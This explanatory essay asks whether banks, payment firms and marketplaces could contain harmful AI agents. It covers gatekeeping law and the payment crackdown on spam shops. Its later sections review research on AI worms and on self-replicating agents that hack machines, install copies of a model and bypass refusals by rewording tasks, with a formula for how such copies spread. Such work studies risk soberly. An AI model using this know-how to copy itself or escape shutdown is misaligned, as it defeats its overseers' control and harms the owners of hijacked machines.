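# How AI agents could gain power without banks, payment firms or marketplaces

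## What commercial gatekeepers are and what an agent needs

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many actions in sequence with little or no human direction. Much of what an agent might do in the world depends on businesses. Cloud companies rent out computers, banks and card networks move money, marketplaces list goods and social media companies host accounts. Any of these businesses can refuse to serve an agent, and some people count on that to limit what a harmful agent could do. Whether they are right depends on what an agent could still do if every bank and seller refused to deal with it.

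A counterparty is a person or organisation that must agree to a transaction for it to happen. A commercial gatekeeper is a business that can stop an activity by refusing to sell, pay, host or open an account. Most counterparties are not gatekeepers. For example, a shop that turns a customer away does not stop the purchase if the shop next door sells the same thing.

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) describes private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers, and discusses when the law should hold them liable for failing to do so. It deals mainly with white-collar wrongdoing, which a lawyer or an accountant might stop by refusing to help. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies the framework to the internet and takes from Kraakman a distinction between three kinds of gatekeeper. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who look bad on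 some simple criterion. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. People who imagine a bank turning away an AI agent mostly have a bouncer in mind. The bank runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify who the customer is before opening an account, and the agent fails it. Such a check is a fairly cheap way to keep someone out, but it only catches problems that are visible when the customer applies.

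### Capability and power

Commercial gatekeepers can matter even when an AI agent is very capable, partly because capability is different from power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to carry it out. Power, in their words, is "the ability to modify one's environment", and they argue that the effects of AI depend on power rather than intelligence. Their evidence is human history. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge, tools and technology. A system can therefore be very capable and have very little power. For example, a model that could design a bridge would still need someone to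 supply the steel, the land and the permission to build it.

Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the familiar worry about advanced AI into two steps: rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so preventing the outcome means blocking one of the two steps. On their account, people who expect superintelligence have little hope of blocking the first and work instead on alignment, meaning techniques to stop even a very powerful system from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis as a long causal chain between increases in capability and effects on society.

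Turning capability into power takes an agent many steps, and at many of them somebody owns what it needs next. If the agent needs computers, money and materials, their owners can refuse to provide them, so refusal from outside looks like a safeguard.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose defences "downstream" of the model, at the places where an attack would land. Against phishing, they want email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training. Against bioweapons, they would act at the procurement and screening stages and restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment. Against a misaligned system, they would rely on the same hardening of infrastructure and on existing institutional controls around consequential decisions, "from financial controls to safety regulations". Only the measures on materials clearly depend on sellers refusing to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor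 do not claim that banks, payment firms or marketplaces would refuse AI agents, or that such refusal would contain one.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how little their argument depends on sellers. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or attempt theft, and they expect that this would lead to its immediate shutdown and redesign. The owner would stop the robot by shutting it down, while the shopkeeper's right to refuse a sale would not prevent a theft. Much of their confidence rests on such owners, who in their account give a system access to consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical ones. This may well be a good mechanism, but it requires an owner who is still in control. Narayanan and Kapoor do mention an agent that escapes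 and copies itself, but they classify it as catastrophic misalignment, which they consider by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

Capability is different from power, but it can be a means of getting it. A skilled burglar and a gifted fundraiser, for example, can both turn ability into resources without a bank's approval. The distinction between capability and power therefore shows that an agent needs inputs from the world, but not that it has to buy them. An agent's reach is the total effect it could have through all the routes open to it, bought or not. Refusal by sellers removes only some share of that reach. This share is the refusal's coverage, and it may be large for one activity and close to zero for another.

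### Conditions for gatekeeping to work

Kraakman set four conditions for imposing duties on gatekeepers, which Zittrain quotes in full. First, practicable penalties must be unable to deter serious misconduct. Second, the gatekeepers' own incentives to intervene must be missing or inadequate. Third, the gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties when a gatekeeper becomes suspicious of everyone. He was writing about when the law should compel gatekeeping, but the condition about market alternatives matters just as much when a business chooses to refuse a customer.

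Gatekeeping can fail in two ways. A wrongdoer may find a laxer gatekeeper, so refusals by most banks achieve little if one bank is careless. Or the wrongdoer may find a way to do without banks, and then it would not help even if every bank refused.

Copyright infringement went the second way, and Zittrain's account of it is the nearest historical parallel to the problem of AI agents. Before modems and networks, a person who wanted to infringe on a mass scale typically needed a business model, because copying and distribution took a substantial investment. A business has suppliers and customers, and the law can put pressure on it through them. The internet then let people infringe on the same scale through what Zittrain calls "the sum of minor favors among friends and strangers", without anyone having to invest or profit. The US Congress responded in 1997 with the No Electronic Theft Act,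 which allowed prosecutors to charge people who wilfully shared copyrighted works, whether or not they sought to make money. Zittrain reports that, without a matching investment in enforcement, the act did not bring infringement back down to its earlier level.

Even a gatekeeper with no rivals may not reliably prevent misconduct. *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon* (Martin, 2021) treats Amazon as a gatekeeper because it controls which outside vendors may sell on its site. The paper cites a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 4,000 items from such vendors that federal agencies had declared unsafe or banned, or that had deceptive labels. Amazon took some of them down, but many were back within two weeks. In one lawsuit the paper describes, a dog collar snapped and the recoiling leash blinded the owner in one eye, and neither she nor Amazon could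 locate the vendor afterwards. These cases involve human sellers and ordinary goods, so they can't be used to estimate how often gatekeepers would fail to stop AI agents. But they show that the effect of a refusal depends heavily on whether the gatekeeper recognises the same party when it returns.

Incentives explain part of this. Martin complains that Amazon earns money on each third-party sale but bears very little of the cost when the product injures someone. He proposes making Amazon liable, expecting that it would then monitor its vendors and probably admit only solvent ones who agree to cover its losses. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, make the point about technology platforms in general. Courts and legislatures feared that liability would chill innovation, and they speculated that platforms already had enough reason to police bad actors. As a result,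 platforms almost entirely escape liability for the harm that bad actors do through them. A business in that position will refuse a harmful customer when refusing serves its own interests, so relying on sellers to contain AI agents means relying on a great many businesses to see refusal as in their interest.

Misuse is hard for businesses to detect at reasonable cost, for a reason that Narayanan and Kapoor give about AI models. They describe a phishing attack as a series of steps that are not malicious individually but cause harm when the attacker combines them. They note that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. A cloud company that rents out one server, or a payment firm that handles one small transfer, has even less information about the whole attack.

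Kraakman's remaining condition, that penalties cannot deter, seems easy to meet. Zittrain observes that online wrongdoers were often hard to find and had too little money to be worth suing. An agent has no property of its own for a court to seize, and courts can fine or jail the people who run it only if someone finds them. This makes a strong case for wanting gatekeepers, but it doesn't show that they will succeed.

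### The input test

Whether an agent needs the financial system depends on the activity, so it is better to look at what each activity requires. An input is anything that a route to some outcome requires, such as computing power, accounts, money, labour, authority or materials. The test is to list the inputs and establish, for each one, who supplied it, whether the supplier knew what it was for, whether the supplier could have refused, and whether money changed hands.

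The questions are separate because answering one does not settle the others. A cloud company that unknowingly hosts a fraud could have refused under its terms of service, but it had no reason to. The owner of a hijacked computer would have refused but was never asked. A volunteer moved by a story could have refused but chose to help without pay. An analyst who asked only about money would see much the same problem in all three cases, even though they call for different remedies.

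When no purchase takes place, an input arrives in one of four ways.

An agent may take what it needs without the owner's consent. For example, it could use someone else's computer or a stolen credential, meaning a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of permission. The owner is not a counterparty, since nobody sought an agreement, and relies instead on security measures to block or detect unauthorised use.

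What an agent needs may be offered free to anyone, as public software, trial accounts and message boards are. The supplier has decided once to serve everybody and has probably never looked at the particular user.

It may come from someone whom the agent, or a person using it, has persuaded, such as a donor who sends money, an employee who grants access, or a follower who passes on a message. That person consents and could have refused, but decides as a private individual with no compliance department.

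Or the agent may already have what it needs. A model starts with what it learned in training, and an agent starts with the tools, files and permissions its owner gave it. Someone may well have paid for these, but a seller who refuses a new sale does not undo the earlier one. The principle of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from cybersecurity, applies to these inputs. If the owner gives a system only the access its task requires, the system has less to misuse later.

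The four overlap. An agent that deceives an employee into handing over a password is partly persuading him and partly taking from his employer. The overlap hardly matters here, because neither method requires a seller's approval.

### Free services still have operators

A free service still has a gatekeeper. A bank has no payment to block, but whoever runs the service can close the agent's account.

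A free service can be as effective a gatekeeper as a bank. *Who Do You Sue* describes a newspaper, *The Vindicator*, that was posting the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in instalments when Facebook took one down. The editor conceded that the paper had little ground for complaint because it was using Facebook for free. He also wrote that the paper had come to depend on Facebook to reach local residents, perhaps too much, and that it could lose its page if Facebook found the remaining instalments offensive.

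Some free things have no operator. Zittrain describes how newer file-sharing networks removed the central website or service that a court could once have shut down. He writes that when the company Grokster lost its case in the US Supreme Court in 2005, the loss had no practical impact on the distribution and use of such software. Open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are similar once people have copies. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose banning them, but they report others' argument for a ban, which is that nobody can control how such models spread after release. The operator of a free service can at any time cut off an agent that relies on an account there. The publisher of a downloaded model cannot do this to an agent that runs on it, but whoever owns the computer can.

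### An anonymous message that causes a panic

Suppose an agent posts an unsigned message on a town's free message board, falsely claiming that the water supply is unsafe. People believe it, pass it on and empty the shops of bottled water. The agent has caused real, if modest, harm with few inputs.

| Input | Who supplied it | Did the supplier know? | Could the supplier have refused? | Did money change hands? |
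|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Nobody new: the model could already write it | Does not apply | No | No |
| Computing power to run the model | The agent's owner, perhaps through a cloud company | Not about this message | Yes, by switching the agent off | Probably, for the agent's ordinary work |
| An account on the board | The board's operator | Not at sign-up | Yes, and it can still delete the message | No |
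| Attention and repetition | The readers | They knew what they repeated, not that it was false | Yes, each for himself or herself | No |

The only item in the table that involves a bank is computing power, and only if someone is still paying for it. If every bank refused to deal with the agent that afternoon, the message would still go out. The board's operator, which charges nothing, is the only business that could make a difference.

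Deleting the message may make little difference. The operator would have to catch it before many people had read it, since deletion doesn't remove what readers have already repeated. The operator would also have to judge whether the claim is true, which Zittrain calls "no easy task" for an online intermediary. Even then, the agent could turn to another board, which is a very small-scale version of Kraakman's problem of market alternatives. Many people still want operators to take on this work. *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers* (Bhagwat, 2025) describes the main progressive answer to harmful content as having platforms filter what citizens see, as newspapers, radio and television supposedly once did.

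An early American case suggests why operators might hesitate. Someone posted a message on a bulletin board run by the online service Prodigy that allegedly defamed an investment bank. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and screened out objectionable material, sometimes after it had appeared. A New York court decided in 1995 that this made Prodigy an editor, with more responsibility for its boards than a service that left them alone. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive to avoid liability. Congress overrode the ruling by statute the following year.

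## Spam pharmacies: a case where cutting off payment worked

The best evidence that commercial gatekeepers can stop a harmful activity comes from the fight against spam around 2011. Much of the junk email advertised online shops selling unauthorised medicines, fake designer watches and pirated software. Anti-spam companies filtered the emails and got some of the websites taken down, but the shops stayed in business. Brand owners and card networks then targeted the shops' bank accounts, which shut down much of the trade in pirated software and hurt the pharmacies.

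### How the shops worked

Most of the spammers were advertisers, known as affiliates, who typically earned a 30 to 50 per cent commission on each sale they brought to someone else's shop. The business behind the shop, called an affiliate programme, designed the web pages, took the payments and arranged the shipping.

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) follows one spam email and the purchase that resulted from it. On 27 October 2010 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent out an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a domain name that a Russian registrar had sold nine days earlier. A computer in China directed visitors to the shop, another in Brazil hosted its pages, and a third in Turkey took the order. The customer's bank sent the money to a bank in Baku, Azerbaijan, and ten days later the product arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

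*PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) counted more than $185 million in sales in up to four years of records from three pharmacy programmes. Customers nearly always paid by card, and their payments ultimately financed the botnets.

### Tracing the money

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the stage at which the shops had the fewest alternatives. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam. Their software visited the domains behind 98 per cent of those links and grouped pages that looked alike, which let them match the shops to 45 affiliate programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The shops' banks obtained authorisation for 76 of these purchases, and 56 went through completely. The company that issued the cards shared its records, so the researchers could identify the seller's bank for each authorised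 purchase.

Registrars and hosting companies were easy to find. More than 80 registrars each served only one programme. A single Russian registrar had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains, but about 900 others were available.

Banks were much scarcer, with the 76 authorised purchases leading to 13. Three of these banks handled payment for over 95 per cent of the advertised goods. That percentage is based on the amount of spam promoting each shop, not on its sales. It also depends on the assumption that every site in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases confirmed with two exceptions.

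The input test makes the difference clear. The prices in the table are those that Levchenko and colleagues reported at the time.

| Input | Who supplied it | Did the supplier know? | Could the supplier have refused? | What a replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked computers | Their owners, through criminals who controlled the machines | The owners did not | Nobody asked the owners | About $5 to $200 per thousand |
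| Domain names | Registrars | Some ignored complaints | Yes | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Hosting companies, or more hijacked computers | Some sold hosting that resisted complaints | The companies could | As little as $30 a month |
| Card payment | Banks and payment processors | Often, since most sales carried the correct category code | Yes | Days or weeks of delay, plus fees and money withheld |
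| Goods | Suppliers, mainly in India, China and the United States | Unclear | Yes | Probably little, as suppliers seemed plentiful |

Someone was paid for every input, but the owners of the hijacked computers received nothing. Analysts who looked only for purchases would have found a possible gatekeeper for nearly every input. Card payment was the only input that suppliers could refuse to provide and that was also hard to replace.

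A bank account was hard to replace because few banks would knowingly accept spam pharmacies as customers. Levchenko and colleagues could not find a middleman who would provide a working account in less than five days. They kept buying from the major programmes for four months after the main study. Many programmes had changed banks by then, but the researchers saw only one new bank.

### What complaints did to the sellers

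*Click Trajectories* proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain card payments with the banks that served these shops. Brand owners and card networks instead pressured the sellers' banks. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, the card networks' contracts prohibited merchants from selling goods illegal in the buyer's country. A brand owner could therefore make a test purchase and complain to the card network, which would identify the seller's bank and warn it of possible fines. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on high-risk merchants and raised the fines, and a bank that persisted could ultimately lose the right to open merchant accounts.

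For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, including some researchers from the earlier study, tracked what followed at 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes over two years. They completed 429 test purchases and had records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

Finding another bank could take a seller weeks, and the seller could also lose money held by the old one. Banks commonly withheld 10 per cent of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a merchant accused of crime could lose everything withheld. McCoy and colleagues estimate that this loss could exceed $1 million in many cases.

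Accounts also close for ordinary reasons, so the table compares accounts that disappeared after a complaint with accounts that disappeared without one. It shows what the researchers found the next time they tried to buy from the same programme.

| What happened next | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 49 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
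| Payment through a new bank | 66 | 25 | 18 | 8 |
| No further successful purchase | 26 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but whether they also forced sellers out of business depended on what was being sold. Among software accounts, 38 per cent had no further successful purchase after a complaint, compared with 18 per cent of those without a complaint. For pharmacies, the shares were 13 per cent and 18 per cent, so these figures provide no evidence that complaints closed pharmacies. The samples are small, and a programme that had only recently lost its account might have returned later.

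The sellers' messages suggest that the software campaign was devastating. In late November 2011 the operators of the OEMPay programme told affiliates that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. Someone wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for pirated software). A week later the news was that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed".

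That was slightly exaggerated. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for complaint. At about the same time, an unrelated banking crisis hit a Latvian bank that several software sellers used, which also helped the campaign. Still, McCoy and colleagues had a good explanation for the campaign's success. A major software manufacturer had pursued every programme and every new account, so any bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately.

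The pharmacies were a larger and more profitable target, and the complaints against them were less comprehensive. They survived, though one affiliate complained in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Their attempts to avoid detection also caused problems. Some tried to screen out investigators by demanding identity documents, which drove away real customers as well. One affiliate said only about 10 per cent of his orders were now being completed. Other programmes hid the nature of their sales from the banks, which made the banks more likely to close their accounts once they found out.

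Sellers who lost their card accounts also tried other ways of taking payment, including PayPal and Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that by all accounts these failed for the software sellers. A customer who wanted cheap software had little reason to learn an unfamiliar way to pay, particularly if another shop still took cards.

### Whether the effect lasted

In June 2012 Krebs on Security reported that spam's share of email had been creeping back up since April, after recently reaching historic lows. Other affiliate programmes were competing for the customers of the big pharmacy operations that had declined. Payment pressure was only one of those operations' troubles, so the fall and rise in spam don't cleanly measure its effect.

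Sellers of counterfeit luxury goods proved harder to remove. WUSF (2016), a Florida public radio station, carried a report on more than 300 test purchases that McCoy made for luxury brands. He traced 97 per cent of them to three large Chinese banks. The banks closed the accounts when the brands complained, but this achieved little because enough banks were willing to readmit the sellers. The shops came back, often at the same web address and with the same bank. Visa's fines ranged from $5,000 to $200,000 for repeat offenders.

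Specialists also emerged to serve sellers who kept losing their accounts. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes third parties who offered card processing designed to withstand complaints. McCoy considers these services essential to the continued profits of counterfeit shops. The sellers no longer had to find a bank themselves, but these middlemen charged for the service, so complaints presumably still cost the sellers money.

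Results were better against "booters", services that customers pay to knock websites offline. For *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), researchers worked with PayPal and followed 23 booters that had relied on it for payment. PayPal restricted the accounts that the researchers reported, so the sellers could not withdraw or spend the money in them. Park (2016) concluded in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that such interventions can limit what the sellers do and make accepting payments riskier.

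Cutting off payment seems to work as long as somebody keeps making test purchases and following up on them. Shutting accounts "here and there", as McCoy and colleagues put it, only raises the sellers' costs. None of the later work followed the pirated-software shops, so it is unclear how long they stayed closed.

### When refusing payment stops an activity

The spam shops ran partly on hijacked computers, but pressure on banks still hurt them because those computers were useful only for bringing in customers who could pay. Refusing to process payments can stop an activity if it exists to earn money, the money has to come through regulated firms, and those firms lose by serving it.

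The last of these did not hold automatically. Banks and processors could charge a high-risk merchant 10 per cent or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2 per cent, so bad customers were profitable until someone punished the bank. Visa's fines made them less attractive, and the law can do the same. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Actions against Payment Processors* counts 43 federal lawsuits that the US Federal Trade Commission has brought in this area since 2001.

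The firms also have to find out whom they are serving, which is part of Kraakman's requirement that gatekeepers be able to prevent misconduct reliably. This was fairly easy with the shops because they had to take small card payments from thousands of strangers, any of whom could be an investigator. An AI agent that supported itself by selling to the public would have the same weakness.

An agent that wanted influence, like the one that posted the false message about the water supply, would need people to read and repeat what it wrote. They wouldn't have to pay for it, so there would be no income for a bank to block. A seller could refuse to deal with the agent only if it tried to buy something, such as advertising.

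Access to computers is different again, because an agent that breaks into one already has what it wanted. The banks could put pressure on the people who controlled the botnets only because those people wanted to be paid. If they had wanted the hijacked computers for their own use, closing the pharmacies' accounts would have made no difference.

Someone who wants to cause damage may not need revenue either. PayPal could hurt the booters because they sold attacks to customers, but it had no such power over a person, or an agent, who attacked a website for their own purposes.

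An activity that exists to earn money can still avoid regulated firms if the people paying have a strong enough reason to use another payment method. A victim of extortion may well learn to use cryptocurrency, whereas a shopper who can't use a card will probably go elsewhere.

Visa's *Report Brand Abuse* is for complaints from owners of trademarks or other intellectual property who can show that a merchant is selling infringing goods and that the goods can be bought with a Visa card. Victims of a break-in or a smear campaign would usually have no such purchase to report.

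## Self-copying AI that runs on hijacked computers

The spam shops used hijacked computers mainly to send email and host web pages. An AI model that could run on such machines would gain much more from them than the spam shops did, because computing power is the one input it always needs.

### Why an AI needs a processor

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, and it does nothing unless a processor is calculating with them. An agent therefore needs a processor even for tasks that require no money, such as posting on a free message board, or no accounts, such as working on files its owner gave it.

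The computer also needs a suitable processor. Capable models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, with enough memory to hold the model. One of the open-weight models in this section takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two expensive data-centre GPUs.

Agents normally get computing power from a business that can take it away. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a user. A user may instead download an open-weight model and rent a GPU from a cloud company, which can switch off the machine. In 2025, the leading models did consistently well at tasks such as finding their way around a computing provider's website, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), but they struggled to copy themselves onto the provider's machines and keep access to them.

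Hijacking a computer lets a harmful agent run without an account that a cloud company could close. It doesn't save the agent much money, since a single A100, a GPU that can run some of the models below, rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

### Spreading through a network

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms relied on a fixed set of software flaws, so owners could stop a worm by repairing those flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses an AI model to work out a different approach to each machine. Most of the researchers are at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge.

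The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, including servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras. In each of 15 runs, they released it from a single machine and left it alone for seven days. On average, it gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest line of copies reached seven generations.

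The first of those averages is 70 per cent of the network's 33 machines. The paper gives it as 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is a share of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm correctly identified on average.

Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine worked, but it succeeded largely because another copy could try again when one failed. It spread slowly because each target required hundreds of queries to the model, and it took about five days to reach half the network. The number of copies grew at a roughly constant rate at first, then more slowly as the remaining machines proved harder to take over.

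In this design, hijacked machines with a suitable GPU run the model, and those without one send them queries. Even a camera can therefore help the worm spread, although it can't run the model itself.

Guan and colleagues write that the worm runs on stolen computing power, but in the 15 main runs every copy sent its queries to a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated network. They used a pool because they had only 30 GPUs for all the runs together. They tested separately whether the worm could set up the model on a machine with its own GPU. They gave it administrator access to the five machines used in that test, and it succeeded in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. A simpler copy that relied on the shared pool worked 93.8 per cent of the time.

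The worm could spread and could usually install its own model, but the Toronto experiments never required it to do both in one run. The researchers also acknowledge that the pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single hijacked GPU.

### Leaving a working copy behind

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that did combine the two steps, on a much smaller scale, at Palisade Research, a laboratory that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In each run, the researchers told an agent to take over another machine, which hosted a deliberately vulnerable website. The agent then had to install a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. The researchers counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered queries.

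The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. Claude Opus is a series of models from the American company Anthropic, and the Qwen models are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
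| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

Opus 4 broke into the target every time but hardly ever got a copy working. The rise from 6 to 81 per cent within a year therefore came entirely from the later steps, moving very large files and configuring a server. Developers want their models to do such work well, so the ability will probably keep improving even if nobody intends it for copying. OpenAI's models improved too, from no successes with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4.

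None of the Claude or GPT models copied itself. They could not reach their own weights, which are on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The most successful agent ran on a Claude model, so Anthropic could have cut it off at any moment. The copies it left behind ran Qwen, which nobody could recall, but Qwen succeeded only 19 per cent of the time when it attempted the task itself.

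The Qwen results are the relevant ones for a program that really copies itself. If refusals count as failures, the larger Qwen model's success rate falls from 19 to 7 per cent, because it refused 77 of 124 runs. The smaller model's rate falls only from 33 to 27 per cent. However, refusals aren't much protection in an open-weight model. Air and colleagues could often avoid them by describing the task differently, and anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

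The researchers also tested whether a copy could produce further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was working when the researchers ended the test.

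One completed chain shows that a copy can do what its parent did, but not how often this would happen. If each hop had a 33 per cent chance of success and allowed only one attempt, about one chain in 28 would complete all three hops. In a longer series of tests with the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19 per cent on the first hop to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The targets also changed from hop to hop, which may explain some of the decline.

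The researchers had rented every machine in the chain, made sure it had a suitable GPU and arranged for each one to point to the next. A program spreading on the real internet would have to find such machines itself, and Air and colleagues think finding them is likely to be the main obstacle.

### When copies multiply

Palisade also built a public simulator to show what might happen if its laboratory results carried over to the real world. *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, an article on the technology site The Decoder, reports that Opus produced 13,000 simulated copies within twelve hours. That is a little under 14 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes, close to the average time per hop in the four-country chain.

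The 13,000 is an upper limit because the simulator assumes that copies never run out of machines to attack, spend no time searching for them, and face defences as poor as those in the laboratory. It also appears to assume that every copy is as capable as Opus, although the copies in the experiment were Qwen models. The Toronto worm, which had a limited number of machines to attack, didn't grow like this.

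Whether a program keeps spreading depends on how many new copies each existing copy makes before somebody removes it:

new copies per machine = machines reached × share able to run the model × success rate

"Machines reached" means those a copy can find and attack, and the success rate covers both the break-in and the installation. If the result is above one, the number of copies grows until fresh targets run out. If it is below one, each generation is smaller than the last, and the program eventually dies out unless somebody keeps launching it.

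Suppose each copy reaches 100 machines and succeeds in 33 per cent of attempts, as Qwen3.6-27B did. If 1 per cent of the machines can run the model, each copy makes an average of 0.33 new ones, and releasing one copy would lead to an average of about 0.5 further copies in total. If 10 per cent can run it, each copy makes an average of 3.3 new ones, and the fifth generation would contain about 390 copies.

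The table repeats the calculation for 100 machines with other success rates. The lowest rate is the larger Qwen model's on its third hop, and the highest is Opus 4.6's.

| Success rate | 1% can run the model | 3% can run the model | 10% can run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.99 | 3.3 |
| 81% | 0.81 | 2.4 | 8.1 |

Even copies of an open-weight model that matched Opus 4.6 would die out in these conditions if only 1 per cent of machines could run it. The share of suitable machines therefore matters at least as much as the model's skill, and much less is known about it. In the Toronto network, five of the 33 machines, or 15 per cent, were meant to have GPUs. At that share, a copy that reached 100 machines and succeeded on a third of the suitable ones would make five new copies. Air and colleagues say that the share of internet-facing servers with suitable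 GPUs is still small.

Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, and that most of them could hold the worm's model. Suitable hardware is therefore plentiful, but the estimate doesn't measure how much of it a worm could reach. GPUs are also likely to be very unevenly distributed. Most offices have none, while a research cluster may have hundreds, so a program that would die out on the average network could still spread rapidly through one with many GPUs.

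Success rates would probably be lower on ordinary networks than in either experiment. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness in every machine and installed no antivirus software or active firewalls. They also let every machine contact every other, which many companies prevent. Air and colleagues used simple websites with one weakness each, and made it easier than usual to get from each website to the machine behind it.

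However, neither team trained a model specially for the task. The Toronto worm used an unmodified model from 2025, and most of its failed takeovers were due to faulty code. Newer models write better code. These experiments are better evidence that self-copying is possible than of how far it would go.

### How exposed real machines are

A criminal campaign in 2026 gives some idea of how many real machines AI agents can break into. GreyNoise, which monitors internet attacks, reported in September that an attacker had used hundreds of agents against PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printers. PaperCut's maker had published a security warning on 27 August. The attacker began on 31 August and broke into the first real victim's system in just under four hours.

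By 2 September the agents had broken into at least 440 systems. GreyNoise identified 395 of the affected organisations, in 48 countries, and many of them were schools or other educational bodies. At one point the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They exploited weaknesses that already existed in organisations running their normal defences, so the campaign is much better evidence of real-world exposure than either laboratory test.

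GreyNoise's account is weaker evidence about self-copying. A person chose the software to attack, directed the agents and supplied the computers they worked from. GreyNoise does not describe any agent installing a model on a victim's machine. The attacker gained full control of an organisation's wider network in only 12 cases, although GreyNoise notes that he did not immediately follow up on every break-in.

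Qwen3.6-27B left a working copy in 16 of the 28 runs in which it took control of a machine, or 57 per cent. By the formula, if a single copy could break into 440 systems and then do as well, it would replace itself as long as about one system in 250 could run the model. Even that many may not, because a server that manages printers is unlikely to contain a data-centre GPU. Hundreds of agents also shared the work of breaking into the 440 systems, so each accounted for perhaps one or two.

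The attacker also needed more from other businesses than a self-copying program would. He had an account key for a commercial internet-scanning service, which could have closed the account. In at least one case, a Cloudflare security product blocked the attack. Cloudflare was acting as a gatekeeper of sorts, but it was protecting its customer and didn't have to recognise the attacker as someone to refuse.

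In response to the Palisade experiment, several outside experts said they worry more about human attackers of this kind than about AI acting alone, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the other possibility, "rogue replication", in 2024. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations, even as models became much better at it. For now, then, a self-copying program would most likely start with a person releasing it. That would make little difference to sellers, who would have no more say over the later copies than if the AI had acted alone.

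### Smaller models and household devices

A self-copying program would have far more potential targets if it could run on ordinary household devices. Anthropic examined this in a report of 12 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test in which the company ran a fairly small model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

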